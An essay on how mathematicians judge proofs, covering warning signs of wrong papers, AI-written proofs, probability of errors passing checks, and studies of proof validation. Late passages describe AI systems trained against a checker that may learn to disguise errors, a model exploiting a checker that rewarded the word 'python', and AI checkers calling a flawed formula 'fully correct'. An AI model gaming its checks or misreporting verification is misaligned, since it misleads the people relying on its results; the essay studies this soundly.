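Experts can disagree about these signs even when the proof is correct. One commenter argued that *PRIMES is in P*, the 2002 paper that gave the first fast and fully reliable test for whether a number is prime, shows three of them: no new idea, no foundation in earlier work, and weak techniques. Aaronson disagreed because on first reading he had seen a big new idea, a reason nobody had thought of it before, and substantial number theory underneath. Another reader agreed that most of the techniques were elementary,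 but said the authors used them so clearly and purposefully that the paper seemed credible.

### The "JVG algorithm"

In *The "JVG algorithm" is crap* (2026), Aaronson rejected a paper for both kinds of reasons. The paper claimed a huge improvement on Shor's algorithm, a method for factoring large numbers on a quantum computer. According to popular articles, the improvement would let someone break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, with only 5,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer.

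In its key step, Shor's algorithm computes the remainder when xʳ is divided by N, for all the necessary values of r at once. The new paper's method computes these remainders on an ordinary computer first and then loads them into the quantum one. But the number of values grows exponentially with the length of N. A 2048-bit number requires more than 2²⁰⁴⁸ of them, a number with over 600 digits. The method can therefore look good on tiny examples but is hopeless on large ones. Aaronson thought any undergraduate class in quantum computing would see this.

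He then asked what could have made a reader who knew nothing about quantum algorithms suspicious. The paper had appeared on Preprints.org instead of arXiv, the usual repository, and he proposed adding this to his famous list. Clickbait sites had also spread the claim widely while reputable science news outlets ignored it. Craig Gidney, who had also been asked about the paper, commented that its authors extrapolated from curves fitted at tiny sizes, which he said is common in bad papers on factoring. William Gasarch suggested that naming the algorithm after themselves was another sign.

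Even a paper's absence from arXiv can be a misleading sign. Alison Miller pointed out in the comments that some pure mathematicians were looking for alternatives because arXiv had begun to require an English version of every paper. The main alternative, HAL, already holds plenty of good work because French academics have to post their papers there.

### Insiders and outsiders

Many of these signs favour people already in the profession. Someone who works alone is more likely to use the wrong software, cite too little and explain what every expert knows, but may still be right. In 2008 Aaronson accepted that a claim about circuit complexity from Alexander Razborov, a leading figure in the field, deserves more attention than the same claim from a stranger. But he thought the danger of elitism was obvious, so he limited his list to "what can be inferred from the text itself". In 2010 he told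 readers not to worry about an author's credentials, partly for ethical reasons and partly because relying on them had led to catastrophic mistakes in the history of mathematics.

This answers only part of the objection. An outsider gains little if a reader ignores the name on the paper but rejects it for its typesetting. Aaronson's own warning signs for the JVG paper were the repository and the press coverage, neither of which is in the text.

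Aaronson's 2010 list of warning signs also includes reliance on descriptive complexity, the branch of logic that Deolalikar used. Aaronson had guessed from this sign alone that Deolalikar had misapplied results from that field. He was right, but "almost embarrassed" by how little understanding the guess had taken. Albert Atserias objected that the sign was unfair to the field, because experts handle its subtleties easily. Aaronson agreed that it was unfair in the way airport profiling is. He still thought that, alongside other signs of self-deception, it made a proof look unlikely to be correct.

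AI has revived the argument about who may dismiss a paper without reading it. In October 2026, the mathematician Karagila (2026) wrote that he had not read and did not intend to read a ChatGPT-generated Lean proof that accompanied OpenAI's preprint on the Partition Principle, a statement in set theory. Some people took this as a reason to dismiss his opinion of the preprint. By the standard of Aaronson's 2008 post, an expert may reasonably decide that a proof is not worth reading, but that decision is not evidence that the proof is wrong.

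### Tao's broken signal

Warning signs in how a proof is written depend on bad mathematics coming with bad writing, and Terence Tao has argued that with AI it no longer does. In a June 2025 conversation, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Terence Tao*, he said that people can quickly tell when a human proof is bad because it contains really basic mistakes. AI proofs look polished, he said, but their errors are "really stupid" once you spot them. He attributed the polish partly to reinforcement learning, which had trained the models to produce text that looks correct.

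In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* in early 2026, he said that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible mathematical writer as well, and would emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said.

In a March 2026 paper, Tao and Tanya Klowden describe a good smell in more detail. Following the mathematician William Thurston, they say that a convincing argument explains why the result holds and shows which parts are hard and which are routine. Readers have good reason to trust such an argument, because a clear strategy makes a local error, such as a misplaced sign, more likely to be fixable. Klowden and Tao fear that AI systems trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which resemble well-written human ones and may even be valid but give strangely little insight. They also describe AI arguments that look flawless but contain elementary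 falsehoods, such as the claim that all odd numbers are prime. Mathematicians now rely more on smell because papers are getting longer and referees check fewer of them line by line.

Tao makes two independent claims here. The first is that good writing no longer indicates good mathematics. Journal editors seem to agree. A New York Times article from June 2026, quoted by Currier (2026), reports their complaints about a flood of plausible AI-generated papers whose errors are hard to discern. Tao's second claim is that AI systems make mistakes no trained person would make. Abouzaid had the same impression, but people remember startling mistakes better than ordinary ones, and newer models have since replaced the ones both men described. Finding out how common such mistakes are would require counting the errors in AI proofs.

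An expert's quick look still seemed to work during the first round of First Proof in February 2026. Scientific American reported that Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, glanced over many of the AI proofs then in circulation and judged them largely bogus, though a few might be correct. This is weak evidence against Tao's view, because if most of the proofs were bad, a reader who distrusted all of them would usually have been right, even without being able to pick out the good ones.

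*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a large-scale test of whether complex writing still signals good work, though it covers all of science and does not measure correctness. The researchers analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They used a detection program to identify abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write, and scored each text's complexity from the length of its words and sentences. For preprints posted since 2023, they then checked whether a journal or conference had published the work by June 2024.

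More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same pattern appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference. Kusumegi and colleagues concluded that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak work. They also warned that reviewers who can no longer judge by the writing may fall back on the author's reputation and institution, which Aaronson had wanted readers to avoid.

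Their data support Tao only indirectly. Long words and sentences don't necessarily make good mathematical writing, and publication is a rough measure of quality. The detector could miss heavily edited AI text, and the authors who relied most on AI may have had weaker papers to begin with. The models then were also much less capable than today's.

*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) studied the same conference, ICLR, over a longer period. It found that easier prose had a slight advantage from 2017 to 2023, but that reviewers in 2024 and 2025 favoured a more difficult, professional tone with short sentences. This doesn't directly contradict Kusumegi and colleagues, because the study compared periods and didn't separate AI-assisted papers from the rest. But it suggests that the link between style and acceptance was weak before language models arrived and can change direction within a few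 years.

### Does AI writing have warning signs of its own?

Mathematicians who work with AI have suggested several warning signs. In Scientific American's March 2026 article, Litt said that models cite published results as stronger than they are, or bury a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. A reader who checks for these errors would spend time on the passages that people tend to skim. These checks don't depend on how the text is written, so they are harder to defeat with more polished prose.

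A proof's subject may also matter. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, a research mathematician found that chatbots' clear arguments tended to be correct on standard topics but subtly wrong at the cutting edge. Every model the writer tried wrongly treated a familiar theory as working the same way in a less familiar, infinite-dimensional setting.

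Bui-Thanh asked an AI system to check his students' proof and became suspicious when it replied, "The proof is rigorous and correct! Nice work." He made it go through the algebra of each step, and the proposition remains in his paper. Later a system called a formula "fully correct" after what it described as a thorough verification, but the formula was missing factorials. The tone was equally cheerful for the correct proof and the wrong formula, so it didn't help tell them apart. Bui-Thanh also found that AI systems gave needlessly long and complex proofs of a result his students had already proved, though length alone doesn't make a proof wrong.

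These are all suggestions from experience. Researchers have measured other features of AI writing, but most of those help identify who wrote a text and are weak evidence of whether it is right. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of 'flowery language' in journal abstracts* (2025) reports on an analysis of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, in which words such as "delves" and "underscores" became much more common after the release of ChatGPT. *LLM-REVal* found a more varied vocabulary in papers by language models, where 43% of the words were distinct, compared with 26% in human papers. Such features could appear in a correct proof that a model only polished as well as in a false one that it invented.

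Treating such traces as warning signs would also penalise people who use AI mainly to write better English. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examined 69,209 health informatics articles and concluded that AI-assisted writing is not simply a marker of lower quality. The citation errors in *QED* are more useful warning signs for a sceptical reader, because a proof that depends on an unproved theorem has a gap, however well it is written.

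## How much a passed check should reassure us

An argument is less likely to be wrong if it passes a useful sanity check, and how much less depends on three quantities. The base rate, w, is the share of arguments that are wrong before any check. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong arguments that the check flags. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of correct arguments that the check flags.

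### The formula

A check misses a fraction 1 − d of the wrong arguments, so wrong arguments that pass make up w(1 − d) of the total. Correct arguments that pass make up (1 − w)(1 − f). The probability that an argument is wrong, given that it has passed, is therefore

P(wrong | passed) = w(1 − d) / [w(1 − d) + (1 − w)(1 − f)]

Suppose a reader checks 1,000 arguments, of which 10% are wrong, using a check with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The check flags 80 of the 100 wrong arguments and 45 of the 900 correct ones. Of the 875 arguments that pass, 20 are wrong, or about 2.3%.

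Suppose the wrong arguments contain a new kind of error, which the check detects only 30% of the time. It then misses 70 of the 100 wrong arguments, so 7.6% of the arguments that pass are wrong. The reader may not notice, because the check flags 75 arguments instead of 125, which makes it look as if the arguments have improved.

The base rate matters just as much, as these further invented cases show (the false alarm rate is 5% throughout):

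| Base rate | Detection rate | Wrong among arguments that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 80% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 30% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 80% | 17.4% |
| 90% | 80% | 65.5% |

Something close to the last row happened in December 2025, when Google DeepMind ran a research agent on 700 problems of Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI checker let 212 answers through. Human mathematicians could grade 200 of them definitively, and 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. The checker may still have been fairly good. If the agent had given one wrong answer to each of the other 488 problems, the checker would have caught 78% of all the wrong answers without rejecting any correct ones. Most of the answers that passed would still be wrong, because about 91% of all the answers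 were wrong before the check.

Long arguments may have a high base rate of error because they have more steps that can go wrong. Kontorovich (2025) calculates in *The Shape of Math To Come* that a system that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, has only a 0.004% chance of getting a 1,000-step argument completely right. This estimate is too pessimistic for a system that rereads and corrects its drafts, and some wrong steps are easy to repair.

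### Why a detection rate does not transfer

A check's detection rate is an average over an error distribution, meaning how often each kind of error occurs, where it appears in the argument and what accompanies it. Suppose a check catches 95% of careless slips but only 20% of misquoted theorems. If 80% of wrong proofs contain a slip and the rest a misquoted theorem, the detection rate is 80%. If the proportions are reversed, the same check has a detection rate of 35%. Mathematicians learned how far to trust their checks from proofs that people wrote, so their sense of the detection rate applies to human errors.

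Doctors have the same problem with diagnostic tests and call it the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, imagine a family doctor choosing a test for a bacterial infection that 10% of the patients have. In one study, which compared infected patients at a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients at its orthopaedic clinic, the test detected 97% of infections and gave false alarms for 3% of uninfected patients. In another study, in the general population, the figures were 72% and 8%. The test looked better in the hospital study because the cases there were clear-cut. A negative result corresponds to a passed check. The share of patients with a negative result who are nevertheless infected would be 0.3% according to the hospital study, but 3.3% according to the general one.

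AI checkers show a similar effect when a stronger model writes the answers. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a language model judged other models' answers to mathematical problems. It flagged 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, whereas stronger ones made an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. These models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the explanation does not depend on the models' age.

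A stronger model also makes fewer errors, which partly makes up for this. With a false alarm rate of 5%, if the detection rate falls from 68% to 17%, an answer that passes the check is no more likely to be wrong than before as long as the model's error rate drops from 10% to about 4%.

How much a passed check should reassure us also depends on the type of problem. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested an AI checker called OSVerify on three collections of problems, each time setting it to reject at most 5% of correct solutions. The same version detected 84.7% and 70.4% of wrong solutions in two collections of competition-level problems, but only 58.0% in a collection of research problems from First Proof.

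### When a warning sign carries no information

The effect of a warning sign is easier to calculate with odds. A base rate of 10% means the odds that an argument is wrong are 1 to 9. On seeing a warning sign, the reader multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of wrong texts that have the sign divided by the share of correct texts that have it.

Scott Aaronson guesses that at least 60% of wrong papers claiming a breakthrough are not written in TeX. If the figure is 60%, and 3% of correct papers also lack TeX, then wrong papers are 20 times as likely as correct ones to lack it. For a paper with a 10% chance of being wrong, lacking TeX raises that chance to 69%, and using TeX lowers it to 4.4%. But if language models typeset nearly everything, so that only 2% of papers lack TeX whether they are right or wrong, the chance stays at 10% either way, and good typesetting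 is no longer reassuring.

Readers may also lose the signs that show them where to look. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, observes that human authors leave traces of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and that this "natural friction" shows readers where to slow down. AI polish can remove it and make the hard steps read as smoothly as the routine ones.

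A likelihood ratio can also cross 1, so that a reassuring feature becomes a warning sign. This may have happened to complex writing in the preprints that Kusumegi and colleagues analysed, and they found the same reversal for promotional language. A reader who cannot tell whether AI helped to write a paper does not know whether these features should raise or lower their confidence in it.

### A hundred papers a day

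A low error rate does not necessarily save the reader much work. Kontorovich imagines an AI system that writes 100 research papers a day, of which 99 are completely correct and one is flawed. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the flawed one and might still miss a subtle error. With human papers, he could use the quality of the exposition or the handling of edge cases to decide where to be careful, but he thinks these signals would provide "no differentiation" among papers from a single source.

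A sanity check on content can greatly reduce how many papers a reader has to study. Suppose the check flags 80% of flawed papers and 5% of correct ones. Among 10,000 papers, 100 of them flawed, it would flag 80 flawed papers and 495 correct ones. A reader who studies only the flagged papers would have 575 to read instead of 10,000, although 86% of the flags would be false alarms. Of the 9,425 papers that pass, 20 would be flawed, or about 0.2%.

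Kontorovich argues that even a system with 99.999% accuracy would be unusable, because nobody could tell which results were wrong. That seems too strong, since mathematicians use the published literature, which he accepts also contains errors. But small risks add up when results build on each other. If a theorem depends on 100 papers that have each passed the check, the probability that at least one is flawed is 19%, assuming independence, compared with 63% without the check.

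When nearly all candidates are wrong, most of the work is in the papers that pass. In the notation used here, Nie and colleagues calculate that the number of papers an expert must review for each correct one found is

1 + w(1 − d) / [(1 − w)(1 − f)]

If 99% of candidate papers are wrong, an expert with no check reviews 100 papers for each correct one. A check that catches 84.7% of wrong papers and mistakenly rejects 5% of correct ones reduces this to about 17. If the check catches only 58% of wrong papers, with the same 5% of correct ones rejected, the expert still reviews about 45.

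### Using more than one check

Two independent checks that each miss 20% of wrong arguments together miss only 4%, because 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Two fully dependent checks miss the same arguments, so together they still miss 20%. If 10% of arguments are wrong and each check flags 5% of the correct ones, then 0.5% of the arguments that pass both checks are wrong when the checks are independent, and 2.3% when they are fully dependent. The drawback of independent checks is that together they flag almost 10% of the correct arguments.

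Checks can be dependent even if the checkers never talk to each other. If 80% of errors are obvious to everybody and 20% are invisible to everybody, each reader misses 20%, and a second reader catches nothing new. The shareholder inequality is an extreme example, because someone who tries p = 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 has run three tests that could not fail. A different kind of check is usually better than a repeat of the same one.

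Most cases lie somewhere in between. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the dependence among nine language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If two checks that each miss 20% had that correlation, they would together miss about 10%. Kohli converts the correlation r into an effective number of independent votes among k judges:

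k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

The nine models together provide about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. The difficulty of the items, measured by how much human annotators disagreed, explained only a small part of the gap.

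According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), twelve rounds of checks by Claude and GPT models found no error in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. OSVerify, which searches for possible errors and then examines each one separately, found a mistake that affected three places. If each round had an independent 50% chance of finding the mistake, all twelve would miss it only once in 4,096 times. The rounds probably tended to miss the same kinds of error, or this mistake was very hard for these models to find. Either way, the later rounds should reassure us much less than their number suggests.

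### Choosing arguments because they pass

The formula assumes that the reader checks each argument once. Suppose instead that a check misses 20% of wrong arguments, and a system writes ten wrong drafts and keeps any that pass. If the results for each draft are independent, the chance that the check flags all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The chance that at least one wrong draft passes is therefore about 89%.

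Letting a system retry until a draft passes can make a good check nearly worthless. If a system always solves 90 out of 100 problems, never solves the other ten, and writes one draft for each, 2.3% of the drafts that pass are wrong, as before. If it can try up to ten times per problem, nearly all of the 90 correct solutions eventually pass, but so do wrong solutions to about nine of the other problems. Then 9.0% of the accepted solutions are wrong, compared with 10% without any check.

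Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that when AI systems wrote computer programs, tasks that took many attempts tended to be harder and to produce more faulty programs that passed the tests. Once they accounted for the harm from faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. A proof checker such as Lean, however, does not accept wrong proofs, so the only drawback of repeated attempts is the time and computing power they use.

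Selecting which results to present does not make a passed check less reliable if the selection has nothing to do with whether the check makes a mistake, as when an editor picks out the proofs about prime numbers. A system can also filter its drafts with one check without weakening a reader's independent check, which keeps its own detection rate. So a reader needs to know how a result was chosen. OpenAI's October 2026 release had 372 groups of results, and the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Those numbers do not show how many drafts the model wrote for each problem or which checks the drafts had to pass.

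Training against a check is more serious because it can change the errors themselves. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system that learned to write proofs through rewards for proofs that an AI checker approved. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of a system's proofs are wrong, and that a checker always catches 80% of these errors and never catches the rest. Training could teach the system to avoid the errors that the checker catches, leaving 2% of its proofs wrong, all of which the checker would miss. But training could also teach it to disguise those errors, so that 10% of its proofs would still be wrong and the checker would miss them all. In both cases the checker would flag only about 5% of the proofs, all of them correct, so its results could not show which had happened. Any other check with the same blind spots would have the same problem.

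In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers, most of them used in training. They concluded that a checker's random mistakes mostly slow learning, and that mistakes a model can learn to exploit are worse, even if they are rare at first. In one experiment, the checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Gupta and Joshi warn that error rates measured on a fixed set of answers may understate this danger, because the model's answers change during training.

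### What studies would have to measure

To use the formula on AI-written proofs, researchers would need the base rate for that kind of problem and the false alarm rate on correct AI-written proofs. They would need a detection rate for each kind of error that AI systems actually make, since errors planted by researchers may be easier or harder to find. If they combined checks, they would have to record how often all the checks miss the same error. They would also need to know how many drafts the system wrote and whether its developers had trained it against a similar check.

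Feng and colleagues could directly measure how many of the passed answers were wrong, but nobody can calculate the checker's detection rate or false alarm rate without grades for the rejected answers.

The model also simplifies by treating every proof as either right or wrong. A proof with a repairable gap or a correct proof of the wrong statement doesn't fit neatly into either category. Of the 63 technically correct answers in the Erdős study, 50 relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended. If those count as failures, the failure rate among the 200 graded answers rises from 68.5% to 93.5%. A check may also leave a reader slightly uneasy instead of giving a clear pass or fail.

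Finally, the formula treats the detection rate as independent of the base rate, which may be false for human readers. People who search images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase, miss it more often when it is rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that miss rates can rise from 10% to 30–40% when targets become rarer and nothing else changes. Misses rise mainly because people demand more evidence before they report a target. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible too.

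Reading a proof is very different from searching an image, but if the effect carries over, it creates a problem for researchers. When only 1% of proofs are wrong, researchers would need to fully grade about 10,000 to get 100 wrong ones. A collection in which half the proofs are wrong would require much less grading, but readers might then catch more errors than they would in their ordinary work.

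## What studies of mathematicians checking proofs have found

Studies of proof validation show in detail how mathematicians check an argument and how often they disagree about whether it is valid. The studies are too small to estimate how often mathematicians catch errors in research papers. Education researchers ran most of them to find out what students should learn, and mainly used proofs that fit on a page.

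### Eight mathematicians thinking aloud

For *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) watched eight mathematicians judge short number theory arguments. All of them did research and had refereed for journals, but none specialised in number theory. Weber gave them one argument at a time and asked them to think aloud while they decided whether it was a valid proof. The first four were students' attempts to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. The other four were harder, and Weber described them as proofs that a mathematician might submit to an expository journal. Only two of the mathematicians had time for all eight arguments.

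Three of the arguments contained clear errors, and every participant rejected all three. In one of them, the student's second line stated that n is a multiple of 3, which was what the student had to prove. One mathematician read this line, said "you're assuming the conclusion" and immediately rejected the proof.

Weber wrote another of the flawed arguments himself, a supposed proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, as 5 and 13 do. If there were only finitely many, multiplying them all together and adding 4 would give a number that also leaves remainder 1. The false step is the claim that any such number must have a prime factor that leaves remainder 1 too. The theorem is true, so nobody could refute it with a counterexample, but a test case shows that this step is wrong. If 5 were the only prime of this kind, the new number would be 5 + 4 = 9, whose only prime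 factor is 3.

Altogether the participants read 225 statements whose validity they could reasonably judge. They accepted 122 without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide about six. They were unsure at first about the other 77 but then explained why each one followed. Weber sorted these explanations by the kind of reasoning:

| How the mathematician settled the doubt | Steps |
|---|---|
| Formal reasoning (a short proof of the step) | 15 |
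| Informal deduction, without the details | 33 |
| Examples | 19 |
| Other | 10 |

Two mathematicians used different methods to check the step that a number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 cannot be a perfect square. One wrote out (2k + 1)² = 4(k² + k) + 1, which proves that an odd square always leaves remainder 1. The other divided 25, 36, 49 and 64 by 4, got remainders of 1, 0, 1 and 0, tried 24² as well, and accepted the step.

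An informal deduction falls between these two. According to a later line, if the product of two whole numbers leaves remainder 3, then one of them leaves remainder 1 and the other leaves remainder 3. The mathematician who had written out the algebra asked how else anyone could get 3, and moved on without working through the possible products.

Examples served several purposes. In seven of the 19 cases, a mathematician saw from one example why the step holds in general. One participant did not understand a formula in a proof that adds up a number's divisors in pairs, so he tried it on 8, where the pairs 1 + 8 and 2 + 4 give the correct total of 15. He then realised that each pair has one divisor below the square root of 8 and one above it, as is true for any number that is not a perfect square. The example helped him understand the step even though the proof was only about numbers that leave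 remainder 3 when divided by 4, and 8 is not one of them.

In six cases the mathematicians looked for a counterexample and accepted the step when they failed to find one. In four they noticed a pattern, and in two they were satisfied with a single example. One mathematician accepted that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8 for every even number a, after calculating only that 3² + 1 = 10. The statement is true, but a single example could not have shown it.

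These mathematicians used test cases to accept steps, although test cases are much better at refuting a claim than at confirming it. Weber suggests that they may have seen how to turn the example into a proof but not done so, or that they may have wanted only enough confidence to keep reading. He could not tell which was right because he did not ask how certain they were. He also could not measure how often this habit lets an error through, because 71 of the 77 steps came from the harder arguments, and only one of those arguments was flawed.

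### Relying on other people's checks

Weber also asked his eight participants whether they would check a student's proof in the same way as a mathematician's, and six said they would not. Four said they would be more inclined to think a dubious step wrong if a student had written it. One of them usually assumes that anything strange in a student's proof is nonsense, because otherwise he would never finish his grading, but he looks deeper when a mathematician wrote it. Readers of an AI-written proof have to choose between these attitudes without a familiar kind of author to guide them. They may repair a false step in their heads if they are too generous, or dismiss an unusual but correct one if they are too harsh.

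Expertise in the particular field matters too. One mathematician said that in his own field he had "a big bag of examples and counterexamples" and a good sense of whether an argument would work, but in number theory he did not trust his intuition and had to check every step. Another, by contrast, said that in an unfamiliar field he would probably believe a proof he couldn't follow, at least if it was in print.

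Most of what researchers know about trust in published proofs comes from asking mathematicians. For *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine tenured professors at a large research university in the United States. All nine said they read published proofs for ideas they could use in their own work. Six said they sometimes read to check whether a proof was correct, though some of them may have been thinking of refereeing. One of the six was unwilling to use a theorem whose proof he did not follow, even if somebody he greatly respected believed it. Two others said they generally assume that a proof in a journal is right, and one of them had found mistakes in published papers.

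Weber and Mejia-Ramos identified three strategies from these interviews and Weber's earlier ones. A reader can trust that other mathematicians have checked the proof, go through it line by line ("zooming in"), or divide it into large blocks and ask whether they fit together to give the theorem ("zooming out"). The researchers did not try to estimate how common each strategy is, because the two studies included only 17 people in total.

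Mejía-Ramos and Weber followed this up by surveying 118 American mathematicians online, and published the results in 2014. Dreher and Heinze (2018), in *Mathematicians' Criteria for Accepting Theorems and Proofs*, report that 72% of the respondents agreed it was "not uncommon" for them to believe a proof because an academic journal had published it. But only 28% were faculty members, and more than half had never refereed a paper, so they might trust refereeing more than people who have done it.

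Dreher and Heinze surveyed 243 mathematicians who had attended workshops at the Oberwolfach research institute in Germany. At least 114 were full professors, and at least 191 had refereed three or more times. They rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they agreed that they would assume a theorem is valid under various conditions. On average, they agreed most strongly when they had checked the proof step by step themselves. Agreement was moderate if they had checked it only partly, for instance by convincing themselves of the main ideas or seeing that the theorem held in every example they knew. It was also moderate if enough other mathematicians had checked the proof, and lowest if the only assurance was publication in a refereed journal.

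Full professors trusted journals and other mathematicians' checks less than postdocs did. Regular referees also had less trust in journals than people who had never refereed. Dreher and Heinze concluded that the 2014 survey had probably overstated how much mathematicians rely on authority, and challenged its finding that experience makes no difference. Their evidence for a difference between professors and postdocs is fairly good, but the referee comparison is weak because only seven people in the sample had never refereed.

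The survey does not show that mathematicians usually check proofs themselves, because someone can agree that a step-by-step check would convince them and still rarely do one. When Dreher and Heinze grouped the participants by their answers, only a minority rejected every assurance except their own complete check. The rest formed two groups of similar size, one that trusted its own partial checks more than journals and one that trusted journals more. These answers are self-reported and may overstate how careful mathematicians are.

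Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos tested the influence of authority more directly in three experiments published in 2009, comparing how persuasive people found a mathematical argument with and without an expert mathematician's name attached. In some situations, the name made the argument more persuasive to both students and research mathematicians. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos suggested that a name matters only if the reader is already unsure about the argument. Unlike interviews, such experiments can show that the name itself has an effect, but these measured persuasiveness rather than judgments of whether a proof is valid.

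Trusting the community also depends on someone having checked the proof. Greiffenhagen points out that researchers reading for their own work, unlike referees, pick out key passages that might contain useful ideas instead of reading from start to end. So a proof may have had many readers but few who checked it. A new AI-written manuscript may have had no checkers, in which case its readers can't rely on a journal's approval or years of use for reassurance.

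### What experts notice and students miss

The four student arguments in Weber's study came from an earlier experiment with undergraduates. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, asked eight students near the start of an introductory proof course to judge them. At first, only 15 of the students' 32 judgements were correct. Only two students identified the flaw in the argument that assumes its own conclusion, and four thought it was a proof. The students mostly looked for local errors, in the terms used for test cases above, by checking the algebra, which is correct in that argument. They paid little attention to whether the whole argument proved the right statement, and most missed the global error.

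The interviewer, who was also the students' teacher, kept asking them to explain their thinking without telling them which arguments were valid. After rereading everything, they were right in 26 of the 32 cases. Part of this improvement came from the rules, because the students could say "unsure" at the start but not at the end. If they had guessed in the nine cases where they were unsure at first, they would have had about 19 or 20 correct answers. The rest probably came from thinking harder. One student called the argument that assumes its conclusion a proof, answered several questions about it, fell silent for 30 seconds and then changed her mind. No comparison group reread the arguments without questions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of questioning from that of extra time.

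Other research suggests that people without much training can be misled by how a proof looks. Weber cites a 1989 study in which trainee primary school teachers accepted flawed arguments in a traditional two-column layout but rejected valid proofs written in paragraphs. He also describes an experiment he ran with Lara Alcock, in which 13 mathematics undergraduates judged a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two of them had a sound mathematical reason. In a study that recorded only verdicts, the other four would appear to have found an error they had missed.

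Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, compared experts and students directly. They recruited 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University in England. Everyone read six arguments on a screen that tracked their eye movements, and judged each one valid or invalid. Five of the arguments were ones that Weber had used, including his flawed proof about primes, and the sixth was about an integral. The table shows how many people accepted each argument in the two studies:

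| Argument | 8 mathematicians (2008) | 12 mathematicians (2012) | 18 undergraduates (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd and even cases with faulty algebra | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Proof that assumes its conclusion | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| False step about prime factors | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Awkwardly written proof by contradiction | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Proof that relies on an unstated theorem | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Integral of 1/x | not used | 6 | 11 |

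Only the first three arguments have clear errors. Mathematicians in the two studies judged them 60 times and were right every time, whereas the undergraduates accepted them in 28 of 54 cases, about what guessing would produce. The mathematicians' perfect detection rate comes from only three errors in very short texts. About half of what they read was flawed, and they might do worse when errors are rare.

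The eye movements may partly explain why the mathematicians did better. The mathematicians did not take significantly longer than the students overall, but they spent 45% of their time on formulas, compared with 55% for the students. The words around the formulas usually contain the logic. The mathematicians also looked from one line to another about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students. Nearly all of this difference came from looking back and forth between neighbouring lines.

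Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for what researchers call a warrant, the often unstated reason why one line follows from another. To test this, they classified each move to a new line in the flawed proof about primes by whether it needed a warrant. Drawing a conclusion needs one, for example, but introducing a definition does not. The mathematicians looked back at the previous line much more often when the new line needed a warrant. The students did too, but the difference was about a third as large. Eye-tracking cannot show what people were thinking, so it is unclear whether the mathematicians were better at recognising that a step needed a reason or just worked harder to find one.

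This habit could help readers check fluent AI-written arguments, because a well-written sentence still needs a reason that connects it to the one before. But it may not work as well on them as it did in these experiments, where readers had to supply reasons that the writer had left out. An AI system may give a false reason that sounds convincing, and the reader then has to notice that it is false.

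### Do mathematicians skim first?

Seven of Weber's eight participants began by identifying the structure of an argument, such as a proof by contradiction or a division into cases. In the interviews, several said they got an overview first and then went back to the details. Greiffenhagen's interviewees also said they look for the main structure of a paper. If mathematicians do read this way, their eyes should reach the end of a short proof early.

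Inglis and Alcock found no sign that mathematicians scan a proof for its structure before reading it line by line. On average, the mathematicians did not look at the last line until half of their reading time had passed. The result was the same for the proof by contradiction, which has more structure to look for because it also has two cases. One mathematician said afterwards that she typically scans a proof first, but her eye movements showed that she had not done so in the study.

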